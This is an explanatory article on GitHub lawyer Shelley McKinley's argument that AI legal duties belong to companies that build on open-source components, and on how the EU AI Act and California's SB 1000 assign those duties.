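# Shelley McKinley on who should be liable for open-source AI

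## Who Shelley McKinley is and how EU law assigns responsibility for AI

Shelley McKinley is a technology lawyer who in 2021 became chief legal officer of GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where developers store and share software code. In an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, she argued that AI regulation should place legal duties on the companies that build or use products made from open-source components, not on the people who publish the code or models. Most of the debate has been about European Union law, which has its own terms for the roles of the parties involved as AI passes from one to another.

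### Career

McKinley joined Microsoft in 2005 as a lawyer for parts of its developer tools division, according to GitHub's *Our leadership* page. Before that she was counsel at Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Magic: The Gathering*. She moved to Europe in 2012. According to her HuffPost UK contributor page, *Shelley McKinley*, she first led Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs in Germany, then took a wider role in Amsterdam covering the company's subsidiaries across Europe. She had spent years working on European law and public affairs before the EU set out to regulate AI.

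From about 2017 McKinley ran Microsoft's Technology and Corporate Responsibility group, which worked on accessibility, environmental sustainability, broadband access and "responsible AI", the industry's usual term for a company's own principles on building and using AI. On 29 June 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the legal department in a memo that she would move to GitHub, which he called "another key job within Microsoft" (Smith, 2021). He also predicted that many new technology rules, including those on responsible AI, would apply to other industries that use technology as well as the companies that make it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act ten weeks earlier.

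At GitHub, her teams covered trust and safety, social impact, commercial and regulatory legal work, and developer policy (the company's dealings with lawmakers over rules that affect programmers). The staff who worked on GitHub's positions on EU law therefore reported to her. She is answerable for those positions, but GitHub's submissions and staff blog posts cannot all be treated as her own words. A conference biography, the Women's Forum's *Shelley McKinley*, describes her as "instrumental" in shaping GitHub's approach to AI governance and open-source policy. Speaker biographies are usually flattering, and this one gives no example.

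McKinley's present role is unclear. October 2025 is the last date for which GitHub's own page confirms her as chief legal officer. An April 2026 copy of GitHub's *Our leadership*, on an unofficial mirror site, lists neither her nor any other chief legal officer. It shows Dave Green, an associate general counsel, leading the legal teams, including developer policy. The copy suggests that she had left the post by then, but a mirror is weak evidence.

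### GitHub and Copilot

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which are folders that keep every past version of each file. Anyone can read a public repository, copy it within the terms of its licence, and propose changes to its owner, who decides whether to accept them. Companies also pay to keep private code there. GitHub says more than 150 million developers use the service. *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly survey of activity on the site, reported that commits (saved changes) and pushes (uploads of those changes) had reached new highs as developers took up AI agents.

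GitHub hosts a great deal of open-source code for training, running and adapting AI models. The models themselves are mostly very large files of numbers learned in training, called weights. Developers more often publish these on other sites, mainly Hugging Face.

Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 and for years let it run largely on its own. In August 2025 GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced that he would leave. Microsoft chose not to replace him directly and had GitHub's leaders report to several Microsoft executives, as Axios reported in *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025). Microsoft counts GitHub's cloud services among its own in its annual report to the US securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2026), and places them in the same business segment as its Azure cloud. The Women's Forum biography introduces McKinley as both a vice president of Microsoft and GitHub's chief legal officer.

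GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code and can carry out programming tasks on its own. It has a free version, and the German technology site heise online, in *GitHub*, described features that only paying subscribers get. Copilot runs on models from several suppliers. Dohmke named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in his farewell post on GitHub's blog, and Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that millions of developers had used one of its own coding models in Copilot.

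GitHub has two stakes in who should answer for AI. As a host, it gains when people publish freely, and volunteers who fear a fine or a lawsuit may stop publishing. As the seller of Copilot, it is the sort of company on which McKinley wants the duties to fall. A firm that thought only of Copilot might prefer to push responsibility back onto whoever supplied the parts, but she argued the opposite. This is only slight evidence against reading her position as plain self-interest, because a company that sells an AI product to millions of people would have duties under almost any law, and Microsoft benefits greatly from a steady supply of free components.

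### One supply chain

An invented example can introduce the terms. A volunteer trains a small model that reads a description of a patient's symptoms and estimates how urgent the case is. She puts the model and its code online for anyone to use. A software company downloads them, adds a screen for nurses and a link to patient records, and sells the result as a triage product. A private hospital buys the product and uses it in its emergency department to help decide which patients a doctor sees first.

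The volunteer who publishes the component is the *upstream* developer. The company that builds a product from it and the hospital that uses the product are *downstream*. Real chains are longer. The volunteer probably started from somebody else's model, and the company's product will contain hundreds of other free components whose makers have never heard of the product.

The volunteer made an *open-source release*, which means she published her work under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Such licences usually disclaim any warranty. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides the software "as is". This disclaimer applies only between the volunteer and the people who take her model under the licence. It does not bind a patient in the emergency department, who has accepted no licence, and it cannot cancel a duty that the volunteer owes to the state.

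"Upstream" and "downstream" describe positions in the chain. The AI Act works with legal roles instead, and two of them run through the whole debate. A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. In the example the software company is the provider of the triage product, even though a stranger trained the model at its core. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in a professional capacity, which here means the hospital. (Early drafts of the Act had "user" for this role, a word most people would apply to the nurse or even the patient.)

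The Act's definition of "provider" covers more than the downstream company. It includes people who give their work away free, so an upstream developer can be a provider too. Whether the volunteer is one depends partly on what she published. Under the Act, a model alone is not an AI system. It becomes part of one when somebody adds the other components, such as a user interface. But the Act puts separate duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models*, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other developers can build into many products. Drafts from 2023 used the term "foundation model". A large language model that can translate, summarise and write programs qualifies, unlike a model that only ranks symptoms. The publisher of such a language model may be a provider before any downstream company exists.

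It also matters whether she released the model in the course of a *commercial activity*. EU product rules generally apply only to goods supplied commercially, but that can include goods given away for free. A developer who gives a model away but earns money from technical support for it, or collects users' personal data in return, may well be acting commercially. A hobbyist who posts her work and asks for nothing is the clearest example of non-commercial supply. A good deal of open-source work falls between these cases, including that of engineers whose employers pay them to contribute to free projects.

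The hospital's purpose also matters. The Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring and the triage of emergency patients. A system for one of these uses will usually count as a *high-risk AI system*, which carries the heaviest duties short of a ban. The same model in a quiz for medical students would not be high-risk. The volunteer has no control over which product a stranger builds.

### Regulatory obligations and civil liability

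People often use "liability" for two different kinds of duty, and a law can exempt someone from either one without the other. Someone who writes that open-source developers should not be liable for AI may mean that regulators should not impose paperwork and fines on them, or that injured people should not be able to sue them.

A *regulatory obligation* is a duty owed to the state. Before the software company sells its triage product, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require it to assess the risks, document how the product works, test its accuracy, and design it so that staff can oversee it. After the sale, the company must monitor how the product performs and report serious incidents. The hospital has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use and assigning competent staff to oversee the system. Regulators enforce these duties and can act even if no patient has been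 harmed. If they fine the company, the money goes to public funds.

*Civil liability* is a duty to compensate someone who suffered harm. Suppose the product ranks a patient with an unusual heart attack as a minor case, and he waits three hours and leaves hospital with permanent damage. He can sue for compensation, which a fine would not give him, but he has to find a defendant whom the law holds liable for his injury.

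Each duty can exist without the other. If the company skipped its documentation but hurt nobody, it faces a regulator but no claimant. It could also have met every rule in the AI Act and still owe the patient compensation. In many legal systems, though, a breach of a safety rule helps a claimant show that the defendant was careless. An exemption from one duty doesn't remove the other, so a volunteer whom the AI Act exempts could still, in principle, be sued over an injury.

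The difficulty of the patient's case depends on which kind of civil liability applies. Under *fault-based liability*, he has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused his injury. For example, the company may never have tested the product on patients with unusual symptoms, though any competent developer would have. To show that, he needs evidence of what happened inside the company, which holds nearly all of it. He may also need an expert to explain why the model produced its score, which is not always possible.

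Under *strict liability*, a company can be liable even if it took every reasonable care. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. In EU product law, a product is defective, roughly, if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The claim fails if the product met that standard, or if the patient would have suffered the same damage with a prompt diagnosis.

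The two kinds of liability also tend to fall on different people. Strict liability for defective products falls mainly on manufacturers, so the patient would seek compensation first from the software company. A claim against the hospital would more often rest on fault, for example that its nurses followed the ranking when the man was plainly in distress. A common justification for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. That reasoning fits the software company well but fits the volunteer poorly, because she has no customers to share the cost.

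### The EU instruments

The European Commission proposed the three pieces of EU legislation that form the background to McKinley's argument. One covers regulatory obligations and is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The other two cover civil liability and were proposed as directives, which national parliaments have to turn into national law.

- **AI Act** (proposed April 2021, adopted 2024): sets regulatory obligations for AI systems according to the risk of their use, and for general-purpose AI models.
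- **New Product Liability Directive** (proposed September 2022): updates the EU's strict liability rules for defective products, which date from 1985.
- **AI Liability Directive** (proposed September 2022): a plan to help people who suffer harm from AI bring fault-based claims.

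## The argument that duties belong to those who sell or deploy AI

McKinley's *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (2023) appeared in *Fortune* on 17 July, a month after the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, still had to negotiate the final text.

McKinley welcomed the Act. She accepted that AI can do real harm, for example through biased decisions about people's access to opportunities, and she approved of stricter requirements for riskier uses. The Parliament's text partly exempted developers who build AI components in the open, and she wanted the final law to keep that exemption. She wrote that compliance is "appropriately the responsibility of entities that incorporate open source components" in AI applications, which in the triage example means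 the software company. She did not discuss what duties a customer such as the hospital should have.

She also endorsed the Parliament's approach of encouraging open-source developers to publish model cards and data cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, where it fails and what data went into it. She treated them as good practice that a volunteer could skip without breaking the law.

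The Parliament had added duties for providers of foundation models. McKinley called the wish to respond to generative AI reasonable, but she doubted that open-source developers, academics and non-profits could meet duties designed for products. Peter Cihon, GitHub's senior policy manager, gave examples of these duties in an interview that year: registering a model with the authorities, keeping its documentation for ten years and running a quality management system. McKinley asked that any such duties be feasible and proportionate to the model's risk. Her position therefore leaves room for duties on an upstream developer whose model is risky enough.

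McKinley wrote about regulatory compliance and did not discuss compensation, so she did not address whom the patient with the missed heart attack should sue.

### Her later statements

By September 2024 the Act was law. Asked in Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source* whether it did enough for open source, McKinley said that "remains to be seen". She was glad that the Act addressed the subject, but officials still had to write the codes of practice, and she wanted to be sure that developers could implement them. She raised the same concern about two Californian bills, saying that a requirement need not be easy but has to be clear and work in practice. As an example of one that would not work, she gave a mandatory consent banner that does not fit the way a system works. She did not repeat her view on who should comply in the interview.

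Two months later, *GitHub on responsible AI, bridging innovation and regulation* (Foo, 2024) reported a conversation with McKinley in Singapore. Foo paraphrased her as saying that the Act exempts developers of open-source components unless "their code is deployed in commercial applications". Taken literally, this would mean that a volunteer loses her exemption as soon as a company uses her code, which is the opposite of what McKinley wrote in *Fortune*. Because the wording is Foo's, it is weak evidence that McKinley had changed her mind.

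Her other appearances add little. She told Capital Brief, an Australian news site, that she wanted regulation there to be "pro-developer". In October 2024 she met members of a French think tank in Paris to discuss open source and AI, but the meeting was off the record, and Renaissance Numérique's *OFF-The-Record Meeting with Shelley McKinley* (2024) lists only the topics.

### Four premises

McKinley stated her rule in a single sentence and gave only part of the case for it. Her colleagues at GitHub supplied most of the rest. Together they relied on four premises:

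1. Whether AI does harm depends largely on how people use it.
2. Companies that build products have the money and staff to comply with the law, and volunteers do not.
3. Open-source licences disclaim liability, and a company that builds the work into a product takes that liability on.
4. Legal duties would lead volunteers to stop publishing.

McKinley came close to stating the premise about use when she noted that the Act's requirements vary with the system and its purpose. GitHub stated it more bluntly in *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* (2024), a summary of its response to a US government consultation. The company wanted regulators to concentrate on complete AI systems and their uses, because the software around a model can widen or narrow what the model does. This argument is persuasive for the symptom-ranking model, which is harmless in a quiz but dangerous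 in an emergency department. It is less persuasive for faults introduced during training. If the volunteer's data included few patients with unusual heart attacks, every product built on her model may have the same weakness, and she may be the only person who knows about it.

Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, argued in a Brussels speech, published as GitHub's *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023), that the compliance burden "should fall on entities shipping products" because open-source developers are often volunteers without big budgets or compliance departments. Cihon added that downstream companies do have the resources. They often do, but a two-person start-up that builds an app on an open model may be much poorer than the model's publishers. Stable Diffusion, an image model Dohmke held up as an example, was released by university researchers with the support of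 a non-profit and two companies, and by his account it cost more than €500,000 to train. The argument about resources supports lighter duties for small publishers better than it supports an exemption for everyone who publishes openly.

McKinley's article does not make the explicit claim about liability, which comes from Cihon. In his 2023 interview, he said that licences disclaiming warranty and liability had been central to people's willingness to contribute. He said that a company that integrates open source takes on the liability, and that AI should work the same way. GitHub had already moved towards this view in its first position paper on the Act, *EU AI Act* (2022). The paper reproduced draft text from a parliamentary committee, including a statement that using open-source software by default "attributes liability to the user". GitHub called some of the draft text "encouraging". Since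 a licence cannot bind an injured outsider, Cihon's account of how software companies behave does not settle what the patient can claim.

The 2022 paper also makes an argument about liability. The Commission had just proposed to make it easier for injured people to prove claims involving AI. GitHub expected this to push providers of AI systems towards well-documented models, without imposing any duty on the people who publish the models. A software company that feared a lawsuit would avoid a model with no model card, so a publisher who wanted users would have a reason to document her work. But a volunteer who earns nothing when a company picks her model has little reason to do so, and the incentive works only if the company has a better-documented model to choose.

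Cihon also saw a real risk that volunteers would stop contributing if they faced rules designed for companies. He said some non-profits that release foundation models might cope by hiring compliance staff, but he thought it more likely that open development would move outside the EU and shut out people inside it. Much of the case depends on the prediction that volunteers would stop. If they kept publishing, the duties would still take up their time, but the public would lose much less.

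### What the economic figures measure

McKinley and Dohmke both used the estimate that open source adds as much as €95 billion to EU GDP. It comes from *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware*, a study for the European Commission by Blind, Böhm and colleagues. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), puts the 2018 gain to the European economy at €65 billion to €95 billion, compared with roughly €1 billion that EU companies spent on open-source software.

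The estimate covers open-source software in general, four years before ChatGPT, and Dohmke acknowledged that it predated the wave of open AI models. A more relevant finding from the same study is Blind and colleagues' prediction that a 10% rise in contributions to open-source code would add 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP each year and create more than 600 additional technology start-ups. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a fall in contributions would reduce GDP and the number of new start-ups, but the finding doesn't establish whether legal duties on AI would cause such a fall.

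Cihon told a reporter for Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* (2023) that around 96% of all software contains open-source code. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey by the software company Synopsys, which found open-source software in 96% of about 1,700 codebases across 17 industries. The sample is large, but it does not cover all software. A payroll program that uses one free library to format dates would count towards the 96%. The figure shows how heavily companies rely on free components, but it has no bearing on how the publisher of an AI model would react to a new law.

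### Evidence on whether duties deter publication

The closest direct evidence comes from *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), which searched Hugging Face's public repositories up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which owners describe their work, 1,394 mentioned the AI Act. Of these, 1,129 made a statement about compliance or about who was responsible for it, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. In these statements, some owners applied McKinley's rule themselves by assigning the responsibility to the people who use their models, whether or not the law allows it.

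In one of the study's examples, the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced that it had retired both models, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act and partly to consolidate "our model offering". This sounds like a company reducing its product range, and it is a single case. But the rarity of such cases doesn't show that the Act deterred no one, because a model that was never uploaded has no model card to search.

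The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers an analogy with a longer record. Franke and colleagues surveyed 56 open-source developers and compared 15,731 proposed code changes related to the GDPR with the same number of other changes. The GDPR changes involved significantly more coding and reviewing. The developers' views of the law were mostly negative, and they rarely consulted lawyers. So legal duties do take up open-source developers' time. The survey could not measure how many people had given up, since it reached developers who were still active, most of them through Twitter and Reddit. Franke and colleagues mention that hundreds of websites blocked European visitors when the GDPR took effect. Some websites therefore did withdraw in response to regulation, though blocking visitors differs from a volunteer's decision to stop sharing code.

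*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a game between the creator of a general-purpose model and a company that adapts it to a particular task. A regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and how large the penalties are. In this game, the general-purpose model's initial performance determines whether the openness threshold or the penalty has more effect on its creator's decision about release. If that is right, the same penalty could deter one developer but not another. The result depends on assumptions about commercial incentives, and it is hard to say how well those assumptions fit volunteers.

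Cihon's prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it to be true of AI models. Better evidence would come from comparing what developers inside and outside the EU published before and after the duties began.

### The California letter

GitHub made this argument in California in 2026. The state's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to embed hidden markings in the images, video and audio that their systems produce, so that people can check where the content came from. The draft of SB 1000, a bill to amend the act, gave providers 72 hours to end an identifiable licensee's right to use a system once they knew that the licensee had modified it and removed the markings.

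In June GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs in a letter of protest. The coalition argued that developers can build on open-source work because the licence is permanent, and that a publisher cannot revoke such a licence. It added that the Act already covered anyone who modifies and deploys a system, and that telling downstream users about good practice should be enough. These arguments apply McKinley's rule in a new setting, though there is no sign that she was involved in the letter, and GitHub's leadership page no longer listed her by April 2026.

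Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US non-profit that supports free software, disputed nearly all of this in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He argued that no generative AI system in wide public use is open source. He also wrote that the MIT licence lets people who pass software on add their own terms, and that a publisher could add one that satisfied the Act. The GPL, a family of licences that require modified versions to stay free, already ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms.

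The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026), which works on video evidence, found Kühn persuasive. It told the bill's sponsor that once a licensee strips out the markings, only terminating the licence can stop the licensee from continuing.

Kühn is right that open-source licences can end, but the GPL ends when a user breaks the licence itself, whereas the draft would have ended permission when a user broke a Californian statute. A publisher could add that condition to an MIT licence, but the licence would then lose the permanence that the coalition wanted to protect. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that people build on open-source software partly because the original developer generally cannot withdraw permission later.

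SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026, gave the coalition part of what it wanted. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes its terms. A provider who learns of a breach can now either end the licence or notify the licensee, who has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and must report back. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. Providers have no duty to monitor what others do with their systems. But the new law dropped a threshold of one million monthly users, so it applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, which on its face could include a volunteer.

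The compromise is closer to a principle that Slater proposed that month than to McKinley's rule. He argued that duties should depend on an actor's "actual knowledge and control". A publisher who knows nothing about a stranger's product would have no duties for it, but one who learned of a breach might have to act, even though it is upstream of the product.

### The objection of self-interest

Kühn also attacked the coalition's motives. He wrote that the companies hate the law because it "requires them to do work to treat their users better", and that they were using open source as a cover. The charge has some basis, since GitHub gains from free components and from light duties on hosts. In 2022 it asked the EU not to count platforms like itself as distributors of AI systems.

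The usual reply is that McKinley's rule also puts duties on GitHub, which sells Copilot. Cihon stressed that GitHub builds AI applications itself and would comply with the law. California's Act is a poor test of that promise, because its marking rules cover images, video and audio, while Copilot mainly produces code. For the same reason, Kühn's explanation fits GitHub less well than it fits a company that sells an image generator. The Act affects GitHub more clearly as a host, since a 2025 amendment extended it to platforms that offer generative AI systems for download.

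A reader can judge most of the argument without knowing what GitHub gains from it, including the claim that the triage company is better placed than the volunteer to test the product on patients. But lawmakers have had to rely largely on GitHub's word for the prediction that volunteers would stop publishing. GitHub could do more than most to test that prediction, because it holds detailed records of who publishes code and when.

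## The AI Act: what GitHub asked for, what became law and what critics say

The main duties in the Commission's 2021 proposal applied to high-risk AI systems that companies sell or use, so it left most open-source components alone. In 2022 the Council drafted extra rules for "general purpose AI systems". The definition covered pre-trained models that others would develop further, and expressly included open-source software. GitHub set out its objections in a position paper that October, nine months before McKinley's *Fortune* article.

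### GitHub's requests in 2022

A working AI system needs several layers of code. The paper lists six, from the tools that manage the computers to the interface that people use. A trained model is one of these layers, and it does nothing until other software runs it. GitHub therefore asked lawmakers to state that code and models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems.

GitHub made other requests that built on this idea. It did not want hosting platforms to count as distributors, the Act's term for firms that pass on somebody else's AI system. It compared the platforms to logistics companies that carry parts between manufacturers. It also wanted the research exemption to cover sharing open-source code and models. General-purpose models released for others to tune should stay outside the Act, GitHub said, arguing that tuning is still development. It thought the proposed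 AI Liability Directive would deal adequately with such models.

GitHub asked for a narrower exemption for complete systems. The Act would apply to an open-source system once somebody put it into service for a high-risk use or took payment for it, including for technical support. GitHub added wording to make clear that high-risk systems would be covered even if nobody made money from them, so a free hiring tool would have had to comply.

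GitHub also backed a sentence that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had considered. Under this wording, when a company builds on open-source AI, the original developers "shall not have any duty to collaborate towards the provider". Commercial suppliers would still have to cooperate, in proportion to the risk.

Dohmke left these limits out when he told the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels in February 2023 that "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act". He called the speech his first remarks on any public policy. GitHub later described the request behind it as a "tailored exemption" in *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, a description that fits the paper better than the speech.

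### Tarkowski's challenge and the coalition paper

In early October 2022 Alek Tarkowski, director of strategy at the digital policy group Open Future, questioned the reasoning behind such exemptions in response to a Brookings Institution article that opposed regulating open general-purpose models. Tarkowski thought the article argued well for the value of open source but did not explain why the models should go unregulated, beyond the general claim that regulation stifles innovation. He wanted an argument that open development itself solves some of the problems that regulation would address.

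Cihon answered that developers should be free to write AI code and do research on models without duties designed for consumer product safety. In Cihon's view, those duties should fall on providers who build or integrate complete systems, or on people who use them professionally. This is a reason to think product rules would suit open-source developers badly, but it does not show that openness reduces any risk, which is what Tarkowski had asked for.

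Open Future gave a fuller answer on 26 July 2023 in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper it published with GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and two non-profit AI research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. The paper gives the example of Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorous portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a public LAION dataset. A reporter could search that dataset and find specific images that encouraged the behaviour. With a closed model, the reporter could have observed the bias but not traced it to its source. The example shows openness helping with a problem that regulators care about, but it depends on open training data, which many developers who publish a model's weights keep private.

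In the paper, the coalition also accepted more regulation than GitHub had in 2022. The paper proposed baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market or in service. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold. The coalition thought a quality management system was the biggest obstacle for volunteers, because it needs a final product to set the standard and staff who know the law. The coalition also asked who would keep a model's documents for ten years when the developers have no formal organisation. EleutherAI itself was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

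The concession may have been smaller than it looks. Another request in the paper was that uploading a component to a public repository should not count as placing it on the market. If lawmakers had accepted both requests, a group that only uploaded its models might have escaped even the baseline duties.

The coalition also asked for a definition of "AI component" and for permission to run limited tests in real-world conditions so that researchers could offer public demonstrations of their models. Neither request was in GitHub's own paper.

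### What lawmakers accepted

The Act became law in 2024. It gave GitHub much of what it wanted for ordinary components but not for general-purpose models.

| GitHub's request in 2022 | Result in the Act |
|---|---|
| A model alone is not an AI system | Yes, but general-purpose models have their own duties |
| Hosting platforms are not distributors | No express exemption in the open-source provisions |
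| Sharing open code and models counts as exempt research | No; the research exemption covers work before a system or model reaches the market |
| General-purpose models released for further tuning stay out of scope | No, but open models have fewer duties |
| Open-source systems come under the Act only in high-risk uses or when sold | Mostly, but the Act's bans and transparency rules also apply |
| Open-source developers need not cooperate with downstream companies | Yes, except for general-purpose models |

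Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act, or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines. The law firm Orrick called the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024).

Article 25(4) comes closest to McKinley's rule. It requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the provider needs in order to comply. The duty does not apply to people who publish tools or components under an open licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Recital 89 adds that these developers should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets, the voluntary approach that McKinley had endorsed. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They guide its interpretation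 but do not create duties by themselves.)

### Duties that remain for open general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they trained and tested the model
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
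- publish a summary of the content they used for training

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from preparing the documentation for regulators and the information for companies. To qualify, they must use a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. Article 54(6) also exempts open providers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Open providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data (Recital 104). All providers must also cooperate with the authorities.

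GitHub and its coalition partners had offered technical documentation as a baseline duty, so lawmakers asked less of open models on this point than the coalition would have accepted.

Article 25(4) is harder to reconcile with this lighter treatment. A volunteer who publishes a general-purpose language model does not have to prepare documentation for the companies that use it. But the article excludes general-purpose models from its open-source exemption, so she would seem to need a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on her model, including any she does not know about.

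The exemptions in Articles 53 and 54 do not apply to models that present "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes such a risk when developers use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. The provider must then meet all the ordinary duties, even if the model has an open licence. It must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

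Making money from a model can also end the exemption. Article 53(2) does not mention this condition, but Recital 103 does, and it covers charging a price, providing paid support or services, and most uses of personal data. Transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, do not count, and neither does simply uploading a model to an open repository such as GitHub.

### Enforcement and the 2026 delay

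The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier the Commission had published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind the courts, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to a summary by the digital policy project CADE, the guidelines limit the open-source exemption to models that are not monetised. Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies another developer's model may also become a provider if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation, though most people who adapt an open model use far less.

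The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Transparency duties under Article 50 also began in August 2026, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. Those for sensitive uses such as hiring were also due to start in August 2026, but now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Regulators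 can therefore already enforce the duties of a company that publishes a large language model, but not yet the high-risk duties of a company that sells a hiring tool.

### A student, a software company and an employer

Suppose a student trains a model that scores CVs against a job description and publishes it free under an open licence. A company builds a hiring tool on the model and sells it, and an employer uses the tool to choose whom to interview. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the student, the company and the employer will each have different duties.

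- **The student** owes nothing. Her model is not a complete AI system, and it is too narrow to be a general-purpose model. Article 25(4) does not require her to help the company. The Act only encourages her to publish a model card.
- **The company** is the provider of a high-risk system. It has the same duties as the triage company, from risk assessment before the sale to incident reports after it. It must also check that its data are relevant and representative, build in logging, make the tool secure, register it in an EU database and give the employer instructions.
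- **The employer** is the deployer. Like the hospital, it must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. It must also keep the tool's logs and tell applicants that it uses the system.

Neither the company nor the employer has these high-risk duties until December 2027, though the Act already requires both to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment, the European Commission said the duties would apply to systems already on the market only if they were later significantly modified. If that rule now follows the new date, a company could sell its tool to private employers in 2027 and never have to comply, as long as it didn't significantly modify the tool.

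If the student charged the company for technical support, she would lose the open-source exemption and need a written agreement with the company, unless both were microenterprises. If she added an interface and sold her ranker as a finished hiring tool, she would herself become the provider of a high-risk system.

The employer could become a provider too. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would probably change its intended purpose. An employer that used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants would then take on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's original provider would have to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk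 one.

### Nobody can recall a published model

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot fix or shut down the copies that other people have downloaded, as a company can with a model it runs on its own servers. People who download the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Critics therefore conclude that a developer must make a model safe before releasing it. They argue that duties on downstream companies would not be enough, because a fraudster who runs the model at home will not carry out a risk assessment. Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024) records that similar security concerns came up while lawmakers were negotiating the Act.

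This is a serious problem for McKinley's rule, which works only if there is a downstream company for regulators to find. It matters much less for the student's CV model, where the most likely harm is that an employer uses the tool as intended and unfairly rejects people. In that case, regulators can act against both the employer and the company that sold the tool.

The Act partly reflects this difference by denying the exemption to models with systemic risk. That is compatible with McKinley's request for duties in proportion to a model's risk. But the 10^25 threshold measures the computation used in training, not what the model can do. A model below the threshold may also be dangerous, and its publisher can't recall it either.

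In 2026 lawmakers went further and banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December and includes systems released under an open licence. It covers systems built for that purpose, but a provider also breaks the law if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The amending regulation lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse among the possible safeguards, and a developer can do both before release.

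The regulation makes some allowance for open releases. If people get round the safeguards, what a provider must do to correct the problem depends on how it distributed the system. This makes sense, since a volunteer cannot monitor misuse on strangers' computers as a provider can on a website it controls. The ban applies to AI systems, however, so its effect on somebody who publishes only a model's weights is less certain.

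### The company may not know enough to comply

The company in the hiring example must show that its data are suitable, but the student chose the CVs. She may have kept no record of whose they were, or may have used the past decisions of an employer that rarely hired women. The company can test the finished model for bias but may be unable to explain where any bias came from, and the student has no duty to answer its questions.

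The coalition paper unintentionally supports this objection. It explains that reading the source code is usually enough to understand ordinary software, but understanding an AI system requires knowing how its developers trained it. Yet it also praises the open-source norm that developers need not help downstream companies. That norm developed around software whose users could inspect everything important.

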